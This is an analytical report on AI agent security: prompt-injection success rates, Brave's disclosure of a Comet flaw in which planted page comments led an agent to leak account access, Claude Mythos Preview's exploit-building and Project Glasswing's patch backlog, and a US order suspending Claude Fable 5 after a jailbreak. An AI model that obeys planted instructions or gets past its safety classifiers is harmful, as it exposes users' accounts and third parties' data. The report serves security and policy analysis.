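The browser safeguards, which Anthropic calls auto mode, combine a check on what the agent reads with a classifier that blocks dangerous actions, so an attack must get past both. The computer-use tests had only the check on what the agent reads, which may be why the safeguards helped less there.

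A score of zero is a great improvement on 31.5%, but it doesn't mean that attacks are impossible. Even if the 129 environments were a random sample of real attacks, seeing no successful attacks would be consistent with a true success rate of up to about 2.3% of scenarios. The sample wasn't random, because Anthropic explains in its September report that the attacks in its browser test came from testing an older model, Claude Opus 4.7. An attack designed for the current product might do better. *The safety number that was zero until someone tried* (Heaton, 2026) describes a commissioned test in which no attack on Claude Code's auto mode succeeded. An independent researcher later succeeded roughly 60 to 80% of the time in a small sample.

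The rates also depend on which attacks the testers include. When Gray Swan added 670 attacks and nine scenarios to the benchmark, Opus 5's attack success rate within 15 attempts rose from 2.0% in the July report to 4.8% in the September one. PromptArmor, which sells AI security services, says attacks in its *FrontierBreach* benchmark have succeeded against leading models from every provider.

### Persistent attackers

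Attackers are free to try again. If each attempt has an independent chance *p* of success, the chance that at least one of *k* attempts succeeds is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives Gray Swan's measurements for an earlier model, which allow a comparison with the formula:

| Attempts against Claude Opus 4.5 | Predicted if attempts are independent | Measured |
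|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.7% | 4.7% |
| 10 | 38.2% | 33.6% |
| 100 | 99.2% | 63% |

The formula overestimates the danger of long campaigns, probably because some scenarios resist almost every attack while others are easy to exploit. But repeated attempts still raised the attacker's chance of success from about one in 21 to nearly two in three. Repeated attempts also worked better against Claude Opus 4.6 when it operated a graphical interface. VentureBeat reported that a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time without safeguards. Within 200 attempts, the rate was 78.6% without safeguards and 57.1% with them.

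An attacker can also target many people at once. Suppose planted text has a 0.1% chance of working on any one agent, and the attacker emails it to 1,000 people whose agents will read it. If the outcomes are independent, the chance that the text works on at least one agent is 1 − 0.999^1000, or about 63%. The outcomes may well be correlated, though, since the same text could work on nearly all of the agents or on none.

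Anthropic considers its tests harsh because real attackers don't know exactly how their target is set up and become easier to detect with repeated attempts. That reasoning is reasonable for an agent inside a company's private systems. It is less reassuring for a consumer browser, because an attacker can install the same product, practise on their own account and send out only the attack that works.

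### The Comet disclosure

In July 2025, researchers at the browser company Brave found a prompt injection flaw in Comet, a browser with a built-in agent made by the AI search company Perplexity. Chaikin and Kaul Sahib report in *Agentic Browser Security* that a user could trigger the attack just by asking for a summary of a page. Text planted in a public comment on that page could make the agent give an attacker what they needed to take over the user's Perplexity account.

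Brave reported the flaw to Perplexity on 25 July. Perplexity acknowledged it two days later and applied a fix, but on 28 July Brave found that the fix was incomplete and sent more details. On 11 August Brave gave a week's notice that it would publish. Its last test before publication, on 13 August, suggested that the flaw was gone, and on 20 August it published a full account with a demonstration. Brave later tested again and found that Perplexity still hadn't fully stopped this kind of attack. It reported the problem again and added a note to the article.

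The embargo lasted 26 days, shorter than CERT/CC's default of 45, but Brave followed the usual practice of publishing after a fix. The practice failed here because Brave could test only particular attacks, and as with jailbreaks, one wording may stop working while another still succeeds.

Publishing was still defensible. The general method had been public since 2022, and Comet's users could protect themselves by not using the agent while logged in to important accounts. The detailed demonstration is harder to justify, since a shorter warning would have told users most of what they needed. Brave was building a rival agent, so it had a commercial interest in the story, and this timeline is Brave's own account. Even without fixing the flaw, Perplexity could have reduced the harm by preventing the agent from opening other sites when a user asked only for a summary. Chaikin and Kaul Sahib asked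 why an assistant summarising a discussion should be able to read its user's email.

Brave published its next findings with less assurance of a fix. It reported a second Comet flaw on 1 October 2025 and announced the next day that it would publish. It did so on 21 October, along with a flaw in the Fellou browser that it had reported two months earlier. Chaikin and Kaul Sahib's *Unseeable prompt injections in screenshots* lists no fix for either flaw, and Willison (2025) wrote that it was unclear whether the vendors had mitigated them. But Brave withheld details of a flaw in a third browser, Opera Neon, at its maker's request.

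Some evidence suggests that the publicity helped. *Prompt injections in agentic browsers* says that OpenAI adopted several of Brave's recommendations when it released Atlas, although its author, Kaul Sahib, is judging his own work. The publicity did not solve the wider problem. *AI browsers were tricked into revealing passwords with a shockingly simple approach* (Horne, 2026) reports that the security firm LayerX tested six AI browsing tools in June 2026 and got all of them to leak data. Most of the vendors had not fixed the flaw when the finding became public.

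### Whether such agents should be on sale

Vendors argue that people accept similar risks elsewhere. Nobody has eliminated fraudulent email, yet companies still offer email and try to limit the damage. OpenAI's security chief, Dane Stuckey, defended the launch of Atlas in October 2025 by pointing to a logged-out mode, in which the agent cannot use the user's accounts, and a Watch Mode that keeps the user involved on sensitive sites. Fortune (2025) reported that he also cited systems for quickly detecting and blocking attacks. OpenAI also designs its agents to ask for confirmation before some important actions, such as buying something or sending an email.

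Many agents can read private data, take in text from strangers and send information out. This combination is especially dangerous because planted text can make an agent steal the data, and critics think vendors should not ship products with this combination while the flaw has no cure. Willison called himself "deeply skeptical of the browser agents category as a whole". Chaikin and Kaul Sahib described agentic browsing as "inherently dangerous" until safety improves across the industry, although their own employer was preparing to offer it.

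The record of browsers with AI agents gives the critics some support. Ordinary browsers have stopped one website from reading another's data since 1995. Darinor's *The Same-Origin Policy Is Only as Strong as Your Browser Agent* (2026) reports that University of Washington researchers tested seven browsers with agents in early 2026 and found that text planted on one page could make the agent read data from other sites in four of them. Attackers have also begun to try this method. Mascellino's *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* (2026) reported in July that the security firm Zscaler had found websites with hidden text intended to make agents send cryptocurrency payments.

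Confirmation steps depend on the user's attention. A person who has approved dozens of harmless requests may not read the next one carefully, and every request makes the agent less convenient. Anthropic has made auto mode the default in Claude Code, replacing many of these requests with an automatic check. This may be safer than relying on a tired user, but it means the vendor can no longer argue that the user approved each step.

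Limits on what the agent can do are more dependable, provided that ordinary software, not the model, enforces them. David C recommends a rule that came out of an online discussion between Willison and Baibhav Bista. When a model reads text from someone, it should temporarily have no more power than that person. While reading a stranger's email, for example, it could not open the user's files or send messages on the user's behalf. This prevents the agent from doing some of the work people bought it for. David C accepts this, and says that a system that cannot tolerate the remaining risk may not be a good use for a language model.

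On this evidence, selling a narrow agent with firm limits seems reasonable. Giving an agent access to all of a user's accounts by default is much harder to defend, because the vendor could offer most people a safer arrangement and let them choose the riskier one.

### What users must know to consent

The vendors' case depends partly on users accepting the risk, which they can do only if they understand it. A notice that "AI can make mistakes" is not enough, because it prepares people for wrong answers but not for a stranger taking control of their assistant. A better warning might read: "If you let this assistant read your email, someone who writes to you may be able to make it forward your other messages. We block most attempts, but we cannot block them all."

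The vendor should give that warning when the user is about to grant access, and name the accounts involved. There is little reason to keep the flaw secret, because attackers already know about prompt injection. The vendor can, however, keep the details of a newly discovered attack private while it works on a fix. If it cannot stop the attack promptly, it should tell users which feature to avoid or switch that feature off.

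In its December post, OpenAI recommends using logged-out mode whenever a task doesn't require an account, reading confirmation requests carefully, and giving the agent narrow instructions instead of telling it to review all email and do whatever is needed. This advice is sensible, but users who follow it give up much of the convenience that makes an agent attractive. Consent would mean more if the safer settings were the default, because users would then have to deliberately accept the greater risk.

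Users also need to know roughly how likely an attack is to succeed, but few vendors tell them. A June 2026 VentureBeat comparison found that Anthropic published attack success rates for four kinds of agent use and showed how some rose with repeated attempts. OpenAI published a single score for known attacks on one kind of use, and Google published no prompt injection results for its Gemini models. Reviewers and employers could use these figures to compare products, even though most users would not read a long technical report.

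Even a well-informed user cannot consent for everyone affected. An inbox contains messages from patients, clients, colleagues and relatives who never chose to let an agent read them. If planted text makes the agent forward those messages, the senders are harmed by a risk that the user accepted. Warning the user does not protect the senders, so the vendor still has to limit what the agent can access.

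## Claude Mythos Preview: a model withheld while software is repaired

On 7 April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a general-purpose language model that it did not plan to make generally available. Vendors of AI browsers, by contrast, sold a product with a flaw they could not fix. Mythos Preview was so good at breaking into software that Anthropic first gave it to about 50 organisations so that they could find and repair holes in their own code. Anthropic also published a 244-page report on the model's abilities and risks, which, according to *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*, it had never done before for a model it was not selling.

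### What Anthropic found

To break into a program, an attacker must find a flaw and then build an exploit, a working way to use the flaw to crash the program, read its data or take control of it. Earlier Claude models were good at finding flaws but poor at building exploits.

*Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic tested the model in the weeks before the announcement. Anthropic put a program and its source code on an isolated system, asked the model to find a security flaw, and left it to work. The model read the code, ran the program to test suspected flaws, and wrote a report with a demonstration. Many copies worked in parallel on different files, and a final copy discarded trivial reports. The model found flaws in every major operating system and every major web browser. The oldest was a 27-year-old mistake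 in OpenBSD, an operating system with a reputation for security, that would have let an attacker crash machines over the internet. A thousand runs on OpenBSD cost less than $20,000 and produced several dozen other findings.

The improvement in building exploits was larger. Claude Opus 4.6, released two months earlier, had turned known flaws in the Firefox browser into working exploits twice in several hundred attempts. Mythos Preview produced 181 working exploits when Anthropic repeated the experiment, although the test version of the browser lacked some of the real one's defences. In another test, on about a thousand open-source projects, Mythos Preview took complete control of ten fully patched programs. Opus 4.6's most severe result was a single crash rated three on a five-point severity scale.

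An attacker might not need much skill to use this ability. Anthropic engineers with no security training asked the model to find a way into a system overnight and had a complete exploit the next morning. The model also wrote exploits for machines that had not yet been updated, given only a flaw's public identifier and the code change that fixed it. One of these exploits took less than a day and cost under $2,000. Publishing a patch therefore endangers users who are slow to install it.

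Anthropic had not trained the model specifically for these capabilities. Carlini and colleagues attribute them to general improvements in coding, reasoning and working independently, which also made the model better at writing patches. Anthropic could not easily remove the dangerous capability while keeping the model's ability to write patches.

### Independent tests and doubts

*Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, by Britain's AI Security Institute, supports much of this. The institute found that the model succeeded on 73% of expert-level hacking exercises, which no model could complete before April 2025. It also tested models on a 32-step simulated attack on a company network, which would take a person about 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish, succeeding in three of ten attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for Opus 4.6.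 But the simulated network had no defenders, and the model was not penalized for setting off alarms. The institute concluded that the model could attack small, weakly defended networks once it had access to them, but could not say whether it would succeed against well-defended ones.

Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) reviewed the public evidence in June and estimated that the version of Mythos Preview given to partners was seven months ahead of the trend, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months. It estimated that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was two or three months ahead. The analysis combined about fifteen benchmarks, most of them tests of exploit-building. Some sceptics who suspected exaggeration pointed out that GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview on several tests, and that its launch had not led to a catastrophe. Epoch AI found that some of these comparisons used an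 early, weaker version of Mythos Preview, while others used tests on which both models scored close to the maximum.

The evidence of a large improvement in finding flaws is weaker. Serious vulnerabilities reported in the products of 21 notable organisations were 142% above their 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. But Anthropic had just offered partners up to $100 million in free use of its models, so organisations may have found more partly because they searched more. AISLE, a security start-up, claimed that even small open models could recognise several of the flaws Anthropic had showcased, though recognising a flaw is easier than finding it in a large program. The model reported five flaws in curl, a widely used data-transfer tool that its maintainers had already checked with other AI scanners, but only one was a real vulnerability, and it was minor. Curl's lead maintainer, Daniel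 Stenberg, saw no evidence that the model did better than the earlier tools.

These doubts do little to weaken the main reason for withholding the model. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) states that Anthropic restricted access largely because Mythos Preview could build exploits and combine them into complete attacks. The independent evidence is also strongest for this ability. In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me* (2026), the independent developer Simon Willison notes that calling a model too dangerous to release is good publicity, but thinks the caution is justified. He quotes Greg Kroah-Hartman, a Linux kernel maintainer, who said that AI-written security reports had recently changed from obvious rubbish to real findings.

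### Why safeguards were not enough

In May, Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) acknowledged that no company, including Anthropic, had safeguards strong enough to prevent severe misuse of such a model. A year earlier, Anthropic had judged its classifiers adequate for Claude Opus 4, but those screened for help with biological weapons, which very few customers want. A program's maintainer and a thief can use the same words to ask for help finding flaws in the program. A classifier strict enough to stop attackers would therefore also stop many defenders from doing their jobs.

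Anthropic planned to test new safeguards on a less dangerous Opus model first. Its safety framework set no threshold for cyberattacks, so it was not required by its own rules to withhold Mythos Preview. Anthropic voluntarily gave up sales of its best model, which makes it less convincing that the decision was made for publicity, though the restricted programme also gave the company close contact with many large customers.

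### Project Glasswing

Anthropic called the restricted programme Project Glasswing. The first partners included Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation. They used the model to search their own code and fixed the flaws they found, usually telling the public only once a patch was out. Anthropic separately scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects, whose code anyone may use and volunteers often maintain. Anthropic or an outside security firm then reproduced each flaw, reassessed its severity and checked whether a fix already existed before reporting the flaw to the maintainers.

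When Anthropic announced the model, more than 99% of the flaws it had found were still unpatched. Publishing the details would have helped attackers, but withholding them left outsiders unable to check Anthropic's claims. Anthropic therefore published cryptographic fingerprints of some of its reports. A fingerprint is a short code calculated from a document. Nobody can reconstruct the document from the code, but once Anthropic publishes a report, anyone can use the code to confirm that Anthropic had that report in April, although the report could still be wrong.

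On 2 June Anthropic added about 150 organisations from more than 15 countries, including suppliers in power, water, healthcare and communications. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) gives two conditions for joining. A successful attack on the organisation's code had to be potentially catastrophic, and Anthropic estimated that a major attack on most of those chosen could affect more than 100 million people. Each organisation also had to meet Anthropic's security requirements before getting access, because a careless partner could let the model reach people who would misuse it. Todd reports in *Anthropic Widens Access to Bug-Hunting AI. Remediating Is Still the Hard Part* that in October Anthropic merged Glasswing with its programme for vetted security professionals, creating three levels of access.

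The programme is based on the idea that defenders need a head start. If everyone got the model on the same day, an attacker could build an exploit overnight, while a maintainer would need days or weeks to write a patch and users would need longer to install it. Carlini and colleagues expect defenders to benefit more in the long run, as they did from earlier automated bug-finding tools, because they can fix code before releasing it. The danger is in the transition, so a head start protects people only to the extent that defenders use it to repair software before attackers get a similar model.

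### Who was protected first

Anthropic, a private company, decided whose software would be repaired first. People who depended on other software had no say, and organisations outside the programme had to compete with partners that could already advertise safer products. Anthropic also had a commercial interest, because it sells Claude Security, a tool that scans code for flaws.

Still, most of the people who benefit are not partners. When Mozilla repairs Firefox, everyone who installs the update is safer. Every new partner increases the chance of theft or misuse, so it is sensible to ration access by choosing organisations according to how many people an attack could affect. But this method can overlook specialised software. A program that controls equipment in 200 hospitals would rank below a popular browser, although an attack on it might kill more people.

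The benefits were also uneven within the programme. SecurityPal (2026) contrasts large companies, which could fix their own code several times faster than before, with volunteer projects, where the same surge in findings had led to only 75 fixes. Anthropic's funding was similarly uneven, offering $100 million in credits for its own models but only $4 million in donations to open-source security organisations. Partners can use the credits to write patches as well as to find flaws, but credits do not give volunteers time to check those patches.

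Anthropic had good reason to choose the first 50 partners quickly and quietly, but by June it had less excuse for choosing partners that way. It says it worked closely with the US government and the security industry on the expansion, but it could also have asked a neutral coordinator, such as CERT/CC, to help set priorities and hear from organisations Anthropic had turned down.

### An earlier delay

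OpenAI had also held back a model to give others time to prepare. Fearing that GPT-2 would be used to mass-produce false news, it released only the smallest version in February 2019, larger versions in May and August, and the full model in November. By then, two Brown University students had published a reconstruction of the model, and OpenAI had seen no strong evidence of misuse.

To critics, this episode showed that a developer can overstate a danger and that others can soon copy the model anyway. OpenAI could reply that the staged release did little harm and let researchers study misuse before the full model was out. Both arguments have merit, but the comparison with Mythos Preview is limited. OpenAI was predicting how people would behave, whereas Anthropic had working exploits. There was also no equivalent of a software patch for false news. During the delay, OpenAI built a detector that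 recognised about 95% of the full model's text, which was not accurate enough to rely on by itself. Glasswing's partners could use their time to fix actual flaws, so Anthropic's delay was better justified, provided they made the repairs.

### Finding flaws faster than people can fix them

By late May, the partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity. The internet company Cloudflare had found 400 of these, along with 1,600 less severe ones. Some partners fixed flaws quickly. Mozilla found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in one version of Firefox, more than ten times as many as it had found with Opus 4.6 in an earlier version.

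Open-source repairs were much slower. Anthropic had found 23,019 possible flaws, 6,202 of which the model rated high or critical. Reviewers had checked 1,752 of these and confirmed that 90.6% were real, but rated only 62.4% high or critical. Anthropic had reported an estimated 530 serious flaws to maintainers, who had patched 75 of them. Many of the reports were recent, and a serious flaw took two weeks to patch on average, but some maintainers had asked Anthropic to slow down.

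Finding possible flaws was the only part of the job that AI had made easy. A person still has to confirm that a flaw is real and decide whether an attacker could reach it. The maintainer then has to write a patch, or check one the model has proposed, and make sure it doesn't break other features. In October, Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) reported a total of more than 29,000 possible flaws, of which people had reviewed only about 6,000.

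The backlog soon became the main public criticism of the project. Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*, reported a count by Patrick Garrity of the security firm VulnCheck, based on Anthropic's public ledger, which lists some of the flaws individually. On 2 November the ledger showed 217 flaws as fixed, another 4,866 reported to maintainers, and 193 not yet reported. Garrity called the project's findings underwhelming.

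Anthropic also publishes a dashboard of totals, which gives a less bleak result. KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026), a German analysis, found that the dashboard counted 629 flaws as patched, because it includes every flaw for which maintainers have published a fix, even if they never answered the report. Garrity had compared the same two records in Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, so it is possible to see how each changed over about two months:

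| Open-source flaws | Early September | 2 November | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Possible flaws found | 26,153 | 37,966 | 11,813 |
| Reported to maintainers, including those marked fixed | 2,298 | 5,083 | 2,785 |
| Patched, according to the dashboard | 421 | 629 | 208 |
| Marked fixed in the ledger | 202 | 217 | 15 |

The ledger's 15 new fixes almost certainly understate the progress. More than half of the reports in the November count were new since September, so many maintainers had had little time to respond. Neither record includes fixes that partners made in their own products. VulnCheck also sells data about vulnerabilities, which gives it a reason to make its findings sound dramatic. Yet even on the dashboard's figures, Anthropic sent out about thirteen new reports for every flaw that maintainers patched.

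Some of the findings were also less serious than they first seemed. In April, outside experts gave exactly the same severity rating as the model for 89% of 198 reports. By September, among flaws in the ledger rated by both the model and maintainers, the model had rated 91.5% high or critical and the maintainers only 51.3%. Maintainers may be better placed to judge, because they know whether an attacker can reach the faulty code. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) adds that attackers were known to have used only two of 442 published vulnerabilities credited to Anthropic. That is somewhat reassuring, but it is weak evidence about flaws that remain secret, and successful patching would also keep the number low.

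Waiting is also risky. By November, Anthropic had marked 1,654 findings as duplicates, and maintainers had repaired some flaws before Anthropic reported them. This saved some work, but it also showed that other people were finding the same flaws, and some of them could be attackers. In June, Garrity's *Observations on Anthropic's Vulnerability Disclosure Ledger* estimated that Anthropic would need about 2.4 years to clear its backlog at its pace so far.

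Partial repair also protects people less than the number of patches suggests, because an attacker needs only one way in. If a network has 100 unknown flaws, and each independently has a 5% chance of being usable by a particular attacker, that attacker has a 99% chance of getting in. Fixing 50 of the flaws lowers the chance to 92%, and fixing 90 lowers it to 40%. Repairing the most dangerous flaws first does much better than this invented example implies, but it requires accurate severity ratings, which Anthropic has struggled to provide.

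### What deadlines mean for volunteers

A deadline can push a vendor to fix a flaw it would otherwise ignore, but a volunteer maintainer may want to fix every flaw and still be unable to. If the deadline passes before a flaw is fixed, publishing it exposes the program's users to attack.

Anthropic has struggled to meet its own deadlines. Garrity noted in June that ten unpublished findings had passed the 90-day limit and that 168 more would reach it within a month. In November, Anthropic acknowledged that some serious flaws were still unpublished after their deadline and gave the maintainers another 30 days. In the same announcement, it shortened its future deadlines, which will leave maintainers less time to work. Anthropic promised to include a patch or other mitigation where possible and to agree on a sustainable pace with each project before sending many reports.

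Organizations other than Anthropic are also reporting large numbers of vulnerabilities. According to Silvanovich, Google Project Zero now finds several a week in products where it used to find a few a year. An organization that can produce reports on this scale ought to take on more of the repair work, because it creates the backlog and chooses how fast to add to it.

Anthropic's newest service shifts some of the checking to maintainers, who since October have been able to ask for reports that no person has reviewed. Anthropic's *OSS Scanner* acknowledges that many projects are already overwhelmed and recommends the service for those that can keep up with verified reports. The unreviewed findings are exempt from the new deadlines, which is fair. Curl's experience shows how much checking they can require. Of 34 reports that its maintainers published, 19 were not vulnerabilities, six were minor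 and nine still awaited a decision. Since 26 October, curl has required people to report flaws of low or medium severity openly, in effect accepting full disclosure of these flaws so that its maintainers can concentrate on serious ones.

### How long the head start lasted

In its June announcement, Anthropic predicted that many other companies would have models like Mythos Preview within 6 to 12 months (between December 2026 and June 2027) and might release them without safeguards. A week later, Anthropic released a modestly stronger successor, Mythos 5. The US government later ordered the company to suspend access to Mythos 5 and another model, Fable 5.

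The first comparable model from a rival, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese developer Z.ai, arrived early. *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Anthropic’s Mythos 5 in Cyber Defence* (2026) reported in August that Z.ai had delayed publishing the weights for safety reasons. A researcher at Concordia AI, a Beijing consultancy, believed this was the first time a Chinese developer had publicly given such a reason. But the delay was short, and by early September anyone could download the model.

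On 29 September 2026, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues wrote in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that models like Mythos Preview "have now arrived". They work for Anthropic, which competes with GLM-5.3's developer, but a US government testing centre had also called GLM-5.3 the most cyber-capable open-weight model. In one comparison cited in *GLM-5.3* (Blanco, 2026), the model built exploits in 50 of 410 attempts, compared with 56 for Mythos Preview. Fasano and colleagues used simple techniques to get past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time, but the same techniques failed against Claude models with safeguards.

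The original partners therefore had about five months before a similar model was freely available, and those who joined in June had about three. Most of the open-source flaws Anthropic had found were still unpatched. Anthropic's prediction that many companies would have such models is harder to judge, because Epoch AI had found GPT-5.5 well behind at building exploits and the developers' own tests are difficult to compare. But the similar model arrived before the earliest date in the forecast, so anyone who planned repairs around that date would have allowed too much time.

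Blanco also reports that Nathan Lambert, who writes about open models, saw little public evidence of serious attacks using GLM-5.3 by 6 October. Lambert thinks this weakens the case for banning open-weight models. His argument is a fair challenge to the more alarming predictions, but a month is a short time, and victims often cannot tell which model an attacker used. Repairs by Glasswing's partners may also have prevented some attacks, and nobody can yet tell how much of the lack of evidence is due to those repairs rather than to an overestimate of the danger.

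### Releases that nobody can reverse

Z.ai can no longer recall GLM-5.3. It had built systems to screen requests and monitor the model's work, but people who run their own copies can leave those systems out. They can also retrain a copy to weaken any refusals it learned.

The delay before publication is therefore the most dependable remaining protection. It gives outsiders time to test the model and maintainers time to patch their software. But maintainers took two weeks on average to patch a serious flaw that Mythos Preview had found, and thousands of reported flaws still awaited a patch in November. A short delay like Z.ai's did not give them enough time to catch up.

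## The US order suspending access to Claude Fable 5

A developer that runs a model on its own servers can switch it off in an evening, whereas nobody can recall GLM-5.3. Anthropic switched off Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 12 June 2026, three days after releasing them, after the US government barred foreign nationals from using them. The government had learned of a report in which Amazon researchers got past some of Fable 5's safeguards. Fable 5 returned on 1 July. According to *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), by the Washington think tank CNAS, no government had used export controls to restrict an AI model before the order.

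### The launch and the order

Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same system with different protections, as Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to a few partners in Project Glasswing, its restricted programme for repairing software. Fable 5 was for general use and had classifiers meant to block dangerous security work.

On 2 June, a week before the launch, Anthropic repeated that it knew of no developer with safeguards good enough for the general release of such a model. It later said that in the month before launch it had doubled the number of staff working on the problem. An official who had read the 2 June statement could still reasonably have wondered what had changed in a week.

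Anthropic gave its account the day the order arrived, in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). At 5:21 p.m. Eastern time, it received a Commerce Department letter requiring a licence before any foreign national, including Anthropic's own employees, could use either model, whether abroad or in the United States. The letter gave no details of the security concern. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality immediately, so it suspended access to both models for everyone. Its other models stayed available.

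Anthropic said it had seen a demonstration in which the technique identified a few minor, already known vulnerabilities. By 30 June it had reviewed the Amazon report with the government and Amazon, and it gave more detail. The researchers had prompted Fable 5 to identify several vulnerabilities, and in one case the model also wrote code showing how to exploit the flaw. Anthropic found that weaker models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could identify the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tested, even the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could reproduce the exploit code.

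### What unnamed sources add

Accounts of what happened between Amazon's discovery and the letter come mainly from anonymous sources. ITPro's *Anthropic suspends Fable and Mythos systems "for all users"* says Amazon reportedly told Anthropic first, and that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, also discussed the issue with US officials. In Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026), sources say Amazon called the administration on the evening of Thursday 11 June, and that at least five other companies called that evening or the next morning. Amazon is a major investor in Anthropic and sells access to its models. It said only that governments often seek its advice on security risks and that it keeps those discussions private.

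The two sides describe Friday differently, though their accounts could both be true. An official told Axios that the administration spent hours trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. A source at Anthropic said the government called at 1 p.m., gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down and would not explain the threat. A source familiar with the government's thinking said it would never have issued the order if Anthropic had fixed the problem or paused access instead of dismissing the problem as isolated. A source close to Anthropic replied that the company had told the government about the launch several times beforehand and had heard no objection.

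### Is using a model an export?

The government's legal case depended on treating a conversation with Fable 5 as an export. The letter cited a 2018 law that allows interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security, and a regulation about goods that might reach the military intelligence services of certain countries, including China and Russia. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), a law firm's analysis, finds some factual basis for worrying about those services, but no precedent for using the regulation against every foreign person.

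A user of Fable 5 sends a prompt and gets an answer, but never receives the model's weights or code. In 2009, 2011 and 2014, the Commerce Department had advised companies that remote access to cloud software was not an export. Congress was also considering a bill to let the department regulate remote access, which suggests the department did not already have that power.

The department could reply that foreign developers can train a competing model on a large number of Fable 5's answers (distillation), so some of the technology does leave the country. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* doubts that this argument would succeed. The export rules don't count giving a foreigner in the United States a program's machine-readable code as an export, even though a skilled person can partly reconstruct the original code from it, and copying a model through its answers is similarly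 laborious.

Legion LegalTech, a customer with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June to overturn the order. In July, Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce official in charge of export controls, told a House committee that other agencies had not formally reviewed the order and that the law did not require them to (S&P Global, 2026).

### How access returned

Anthropic's technical staff met Commerce officials on 15 June, according to News Times' *Lutnick's Letter to Anthropic Warned of Curbs on Top AI Models* (2026), a reprint of a Bloomberg report. On 26 June Howard Lutnick, the Commerce Secretary, wrote that approved organisations and their foreign employees could use Mythos 5 again. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) adds that Anthropic's own foreign employees also regained access, but that the restrictions on Fable 5 remained. Mythos 5 came back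 first although it had fewer safeguards than Fable 5, but the government knew who would be using it.

The government lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 became available worldwide the next day, about 19 days after the shutdown. Mythos 5 was still limited to selected US organisations, so Glasswing's foreign partners had to wait longer.

By then, Anthropic had trained a new classifier, which it says blocks the technique in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time. Blocked requests go to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, and the user is notified. The new classifier also blocks harmless programming requests more often. Anthropic promised to give the government earlier access to powerful new models and their safeguards, tell it about significant jailbreaks, and set aside staff and computing power for joint research. Anthropic did not say in its announcement whether the government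 made any of this a condition of lifting the order.

### Should the government have acted?

A regulator that learns of a flaw in a dangerous product cannot wait until someone is hurt. Anthropic itself said that Mythos 5 was better at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities than all but the most skilled human experts, and Fable 5's safeguards kept that ability from the public. Amazon's researchers had got past some of those safeguards within days, and officials could not have known that Friday how much further the technique might go. A suspension is also easy to reverse, unlike a successful attack on a hospital or power grid.

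Other evidence suggested that skilled people could get past the safeguards. CNAS, citing Anthropic's own report on Fable 5, notes that Britain's AI Security Institute built a jailbreak for single exchanges within hours and extended it to longer tasks within days. Anthropic said no tester had found a universal jailbreak in thousands of hours of work, but it expected that somebody eventually would.

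But this finding seems to have given attackers very little. Katie Moussouris, chief executive of Luta Security, read the Amazon report at Anthropic's request and told Axios that the researchers had asked the kind of questions that defenders ask every day. She argued elsewhere that they had not bypassed any safeguard. Anthropic, however, accepts that the technique got past a classifier. It calls the result routine defensive work, yet under its published rules Fable 5 should not generate exploits automatically. The safeguards therefore arguably failed at something they were meant to do, even if the failure was harmless because other models could do the same.

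Anyone with the report and access to a few public models could have made that comparison quickly. Anthropic also says that researchers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's testing centre, examined both the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". If so, the department's experts thought well of the safeguards in place when it acted. The government has said less publicly about its reasons. CNAS reports only that the government called the source of the jailbreak report a "highly credible trusted partner".

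The order was also poorly matched to the danger. An American criminal could have used the jailbreak as easily as a foreign one, but the ban covered foreign engineers working to defend US companies. It also covered Mythos 5, even though vetted partners already had permission to do much of the work that Fable 5's safeguards blocked. More than 100 cybersecurity leaders, including Moussouris, signed an open letter asking the administration to reverse the restrictions. According to *Feds freaked over Fable 5 after simple 'fix this code' prompt*, they warned that it was dangerous to take the best tools from defenders while adversaries were advancing quickly.

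Ordinary customers lost a service without warning. *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, a note from another law firm, Greenberg Traurig, pointed out that companies had built such models into sales systems and programming tools, some of which switch automatically to the newest version of a model. These companies had to find every connection to Fable 5 and decide whether another model could safely replace it.

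No public standard defined how bad a jailbreak had to be before the government would act. Anthropic argued that if any narrow jailbreak were enough, no developer could release a new model. That is probably right. In June, Apostol Vassilev of the US standards agency NIST published a proof that no finite set of guardrails can withstand every possible hostile prompt, according to Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?*

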